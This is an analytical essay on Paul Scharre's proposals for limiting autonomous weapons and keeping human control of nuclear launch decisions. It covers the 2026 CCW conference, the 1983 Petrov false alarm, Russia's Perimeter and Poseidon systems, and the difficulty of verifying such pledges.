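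Verification is another weakness. Scharre told 80,000 Hours, in a discussion of nuclear weapons, that inspectors can count missile silos but that limits on automation are hidden in software and procedures. A country that revealed enough to reassure its rivals might also reveal how to attack it. An antipersonnel ban would be at least as hard to check, since a software update might be enough to make an anti-vehicle drone target people. Wreckage can help afterwards, as it did in Zaporizhzhia, but it may not show what a drone was programmed to target.

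Scharre, again speaking about nuclear weapons, replied that many arms control agreements have no inspections, and that a country can keep to a rule it thinks wise whatever others do. The United States would not want biological weapons, he said, even if some other countries had small secret programmes. This argument is weaker for antipersonnel drones because it depends on armies seeing little value in them, and the war in Ukraine suggests that an army under heavy jamming may find them very useful.

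McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that battlefield incentives will push human targeting aside completely. Scharre similarly warns of restraints that vanish when a war begins. His ban would probably hold better among countries at peace than in the wars where it mattered most.

### Binding law and the November 2026 conference

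Campaigners think it was a mistake to make the declaration voluntary. On the day it appeared, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) quoted Michael Klare, who said that any state, including the United States, could endorse the principles and then "violate them with impunity". The association wanted negotiations to ensure continued human control of autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Will REAIM live up to its…aims?* (2024) argued that the declaration "fell woefully short" of calling for new law, and urged states to start treaty negotiations through the General Assembly, where a small minority cannot block them.

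Scharre shares much of their diagnosis, and he was willing to see his minimum standard become law. They disagree mainly about whether a treaty is worth having if the strongest armies stay out. Klare's objection applies equally to a voluntary version of Scharre's rules. A specific rule would at least make violations easier to recognise, because an army that had promised not to field drones built to hunt people would plainly break that promise by fielding one.

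The CCW's review conference in Geneva in November 2026 tested the campaigners' approach. Halfway through the week, a large majority supported them, according to the title of a Stop Killer Robots update, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The main proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and that by Thursday evening the operative parts of the proposal were all in square brackets, which meant states had not agreed on them. The majority gradually gave up its demand for a protocol. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still referred to negotiating an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three, states had dropped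 both and agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal force was undecided.

Løvold says that the United States and Russia both weakened the text during the week, but that Russia made the final refusals. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that negotiators insisted the result was better than nothing. The 128 countries will keep talking until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

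The outcome strongly supports Scharre's view of the consensus rule, since one delegation removed a verb that most delegations wanted. It gives less support to his hope that governments can find a middle way. The words deleted on Saturday morning would have allowed for a narrow ban like his as well as a total one, and Russia rejected them before learning which weapons they would cover. Russia and the United States may accept a modest proposal more easily than a sweeping one, but in Geneva neither showed much interest in any binding rule.

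## What does he say they leave out on nuclear weapons?

Scharre expects governments to agree more easily on nuclear weapons than on autonomous drones. In Foreign Affairs, he called human control of nuclear weapons "an easy starting point" for an international agreement, and he told 80,000 Hours that it was "a really low bar to clear". Ahead of an earlier meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, another expert made a similar point to Breaking Defense: "even the craziest dictator can probably agree". Yet the declaration has not covered nuclear weapons since the United States removed the clause on them.

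Scharre thinks this gap is serious because a mistake could do so much harm. Depp and Scharre warn that without formal agreements, states may automate their nuclear operations bit by bit and end up with risks that nobody chose.

### A false alarm in 1983

Scharre's main example is Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel on duty in a bunker outside Moscow one night in September 1983. The Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov had little time. He knew the satellites were new and suspected they might not work. He also thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. He called the early-warning radar operators, who saw nothing. He told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning, though he later said he had put the odds of a real attack at about even. He was right, as the satellites had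 registered sunlight glinting off clouds as missile launches.

Scharre told 80,000 Hours that an automated system in Petrov's place would have done whatever its programmers had told it to. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that a modern language model might reason about five missiles much as Petrov did. Scharre conceded that it might, but asked how reliably. Nobody has data on real surprise nuclear attacks to train a model on, and AI often does badly in situations unlike its training data. Engineers also can't test a warning system in a real nuclear attack the way they can test a self-driving car on real roads.

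This argument is stronger than the story of Petrov, one man who guessed correctly at even odds. It also applies partly to people, because no army can test how its officers would react to a real attack. Scharre's other reason for preferring people is that they understand what is at stake.

He also pointed to a Soviet system called VRYAN, which used signs such as the size of American blood-bank stocks to estimate the likelihood of a surprise attack. The KGB rewarded its agents for sending reports, so the data the system used was worthless.

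Scharre accepts some uses of AI in nuclear operations. Image-recognition software could track mobile missile launchers, and faster processing could give leaders more time to decide. He also suggested training an AI system to argue that an alarm is false, so that officers would check whether a training tape or a research rocket had caused it. Such a system could still be wrong, but its errors would tend to delay a launch.

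### Perimeter and Poseidon

Depp and Scharre use two Russian systems to show that other governments may accept more risk than the United States would. The Soviet Union reportedly built the first, Perimeter, in the 1980s in case an American strike killed its leaders. Once activated, Perimeter uses sensors to look for signs of a nuclear attack. If it detects one, it waits a set time for a signal from senior commanders. If no signal comes, it bypasses the normal chain of command and gives a fairly junior officer the authority to launch. Russian officials said in 2018 that they had improved the system.

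Perimeter's rationale is that leaders who know retaliation is guaranteed can take longer to assess a doubtful warning. But if the sensors are wrong and communications fail at the same time, it could lead to an accidental nuclear war.

Perimeter also shows how weak a bare promise of human control could be. A person still makes the final decision, so Russia could plausibly say that it already keeps a human in the loop. But the officer in the bunker would face Petrov's problem with the power to launch and no commander to consult.

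The other system is Poseidon, a nuclear-armed autonomous underwater drone that Russia was developing when Depp and Scharre wrote. Russia reportedly intends it for retaliation against the United States, but has not made clear how it would use the drone.

### What Scharre and Depp proposed

In January 2024, Depp and Scharre called for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to commit to human control of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already done so, which left Russia and China to persuade. Depp and Scharre argued that even if those two refused, the United States should clarify its own policy and work with other nuclear-armed states.

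They also wanted the United States to pledge never to build a "dead hand", a system like Perimeter that could launch a nuclear strike after an attack had killed the country's leaders. American policy already appeared to rule one out, but some American analysts had proposed building one in response to AI and hypersonic missiles. Depp and Scharre wanted the United States to make its retaliatory forces harder to destroy instead.

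A bill introduced in Congress in April 2023 would have denied funding to any system that launches nuclear weapons without "meaningful human control". Depp and Scharre saw an advantage in putting the rule into law, because a later administration more willing to take risks could not drop it on its own. Congress had passed a similar law in the 1980s that required a human decision before strategic missile defences could be used.

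In February 2024 Scharre proposed in Foreign Affairs that the United States and Britain lead the effort, since Britain also had a policy of human control. They would seek matching statements from the other nuclear powers or, ideally, a joint agreement. He also wanted the United States to press China in their new talks on AI. But in December 2025 the United States and Britain both voted against the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command. The votes did not change either country's policy, but they make the two countries less obvious leaders of an international campaign.

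### Why is a nuclear-armed drone different from a missile?

Depp and Scharre also want the Pentagon to promise not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft that can return to base, such as drone bombers and undersea vehicles. Nuclear missiles have no crew either, so it may seem odd to accept them but not nuclear-armed drones.

A person who decides to launch a missile is also deciding to strike, because the missile then flies to its target.

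With a drone, a government can launch before it decides whether to attack. It might send one on patrol during a crisis to warn a rival, or to have a nuclear weapon closer to its target. While the drone is away, the government depends on a communications link and the drone's software to keep control of the weapon. If leaders then decide to strike or to bring the drone home, their order has to reach it and the drone has to follow it correctly. If the link fails before then, the drone does what it was programmed to do.

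A crewed bomber can also go on patrol and turn back, but its crew keep physical control of the weapon until someone decides to use it. This matters for the new American B-21 bomber, which will eventually be able to fly without a crew. In 2016 the general then in charge of the Air Force's nuclear bombers said the B-21 would always have a crew on nuclear missions, but that was not official policy.

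The American military has lost control of drones before. In 2011 operators lost contact with a secret RQ-170 stealth drone, which ended up in Iran's possession. In 2017 a small Army drone flew more than 600 miles from Arizona to Denver after losing its link to its operators. Either incident could have been catastrophic if the drone had been carrying a nuclear weapon.

It is unclear whether a similar Russian pledge would cover Poseidon, which works like a slow missile if Russia sends it straight to a target. The danger Depp and Scharre describe arises if Russia instead sends it out to wait for orders.

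### Why isn't a human in the loop enough?

A person can take part in a decision without being in control of it. Early in the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot missile systems shot down two friendly aircraft. Humans were in the loop both times, but Depp and Scharre say they did not fully understand the systems they were operating. People tend to trust machines too much, and they find it hard to watch a machine for hours and then suddenly notice a mistake and take over. Petrov may have done better partly because he distrusted his equipment.

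Nobody has defined which decisions the phrase covers, either. The Pentagon promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Depp and Scharre ask whether an officer could simply hand the president an algorithm's recommendation to attack, or would have to examine the data and form a judgment.

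They give an example of why this matters. Suppose software detects that a rival is fueling a missile. If it reports "fueling", an analyst may look for more information. If it reports "preparing to launch", that label is already a conclusion, and it may be wrong. The choice of label could affect the president's decision even if people made every later judgment.

The clause removed from the declaration used nearly the same words as the Pentagon's promise, so restoring it would not answer these questions. Depp and Scharre want more specific guidance on design, training and procedures. The United States already checks a possible missile attack with two independent kinds of sensor, such as satellites and radar. Depp and Scharre ask, for example, whether it should also use two AI systems with different algorithms and training data, so that both are less likely to make the same error.

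Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that AI used for ordinary intelligence work could influence nuclear decisions without leaders knowing it. For example, an analyst might use a language model to help write an assessment that is later used in nuclear planning. A rule about who authorises a launch would not cover this use. Shanahan wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

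Accounts differ on how far nuclear powers have gone. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any of them intended to put AI directly into their nuclear command systems, but the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to do so. In June 2026 Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though work on cybersecurity for nuclear communications continued. The Pentagon was concentrating on uses such as planning and intelligence analysis. That is only partly reassuring, because intelligence analysis is one of the indirect routes that worry Shanahan.

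### What have governments agreed outside the declaration?

In a joint 2022 paper, the United States, Britain and France promised human control of nuclear weapons but, as Shanahan points out, did not mention AI. Britain was more explicit in its defence AI strategy that year, promising to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems".

The Seoul Blueprint repeated the call for human control in September 2024, but China did not endorse it and the document set out no penalties for violations, according to AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024).

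Two months later in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese government's summary was similar to the White House statement, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported. So the Blueprint's nuclear paragraph probably had little to do with China's refusal to endorse it.

Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the agreement did not come from a fear that either country was about to give AI control of its weapons, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). This supports Scharre's view that the rule is easy to accept, but also suggests neither country had to change anything.

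Four of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have now made some form of statement promising human control over nuclear decisions. Russia, which has both Perimeter and Poseidon, is the exception. Horowitz (2026) describes the four as saying they will not integrate AI into key nuclear decisions. That goes further than their statements, which still allow AI to inform the people deciding.

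In June 2026, Scharre and Depp called all this "modest progress" and China's statement a "valuable first step" that left much work to do. That seems fair, since the agreement with China is more valuable than another signature from an American ally but settles none of the questions they asked in 2024.

The November 2026 understanding between Donald Trump and Xi is even less specific. After returning from their meeting in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". His remarks reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) did not mention nuclear weapons, though a nuclear launch would be a major military action. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge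 of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Other nuclear diplomacy has gone badly. New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, and the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without an agreed document. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments find it easy to disavow AI launch decisions but have not yet formally committed to renouncing them.

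### Does it matter that nobody can check?

No nuclear power will let a rival inspect the software and procedures of its command system. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. These may reduce misunderstandings, but Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that they include no means of verification.

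Scharre replied to 80,000 Hours that the United States will not automate nuclear launch whatever other countries do, so it loses nothing by encouraging them to adopt the same rule. This is a good reason to promote the rule, because even if Russia promised to follow it and then broke the promise, the United States would be no worse off as long as it had not relied on that promise.

The reply fails when what a government thinks is wise depends on what its rivals do. Suppose a country fears that an enemy's AI will soon be able to find its submarines and mobile missile launchers. It can no longer be sure of retaliating after an attack, so it may want to launch faster or build something like Perimeter. It would then matter a great deal whether the enemy had automated its own forces, and a promise nobody could check would offer little reassurance.

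Scharre makes part of this argument himself. He thinks it would be extremely hard to destroy all of a country's nuclear weapons in a strike, but that a country might feel vulnerable anyway. He believes this fear partly explains China's nuclear build-up. Shanahan adds that merely believing a rival is reducing human oversight could be destabilising. Depp and Scharre's remedy is stronger retaliatory forces, which may work for the United States but would be harder for a country with a small arsenal.

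Some governments may also want automation because they see it as an advantage. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. A threat is generally easier to believe if the leader making it cannot back out. A government that saw automation this way would not share the American view that it is unwise, so Scharre's comparison with biological weapons, which could easily harm the country using them, would not apply. The Soviet Union evidently thought Perimeter was worth its dangers.

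His proposal on drones might be somewhat easier to check. Large undersea vehicles have to come into port, so a country could not easily hide that it had them, though observers might struggle to tell what the vehicles carried. Scharre also wants countries to find credible ways to reassure one another about automation inside command systems, but he admitted he was "not totally sure what that looks like".
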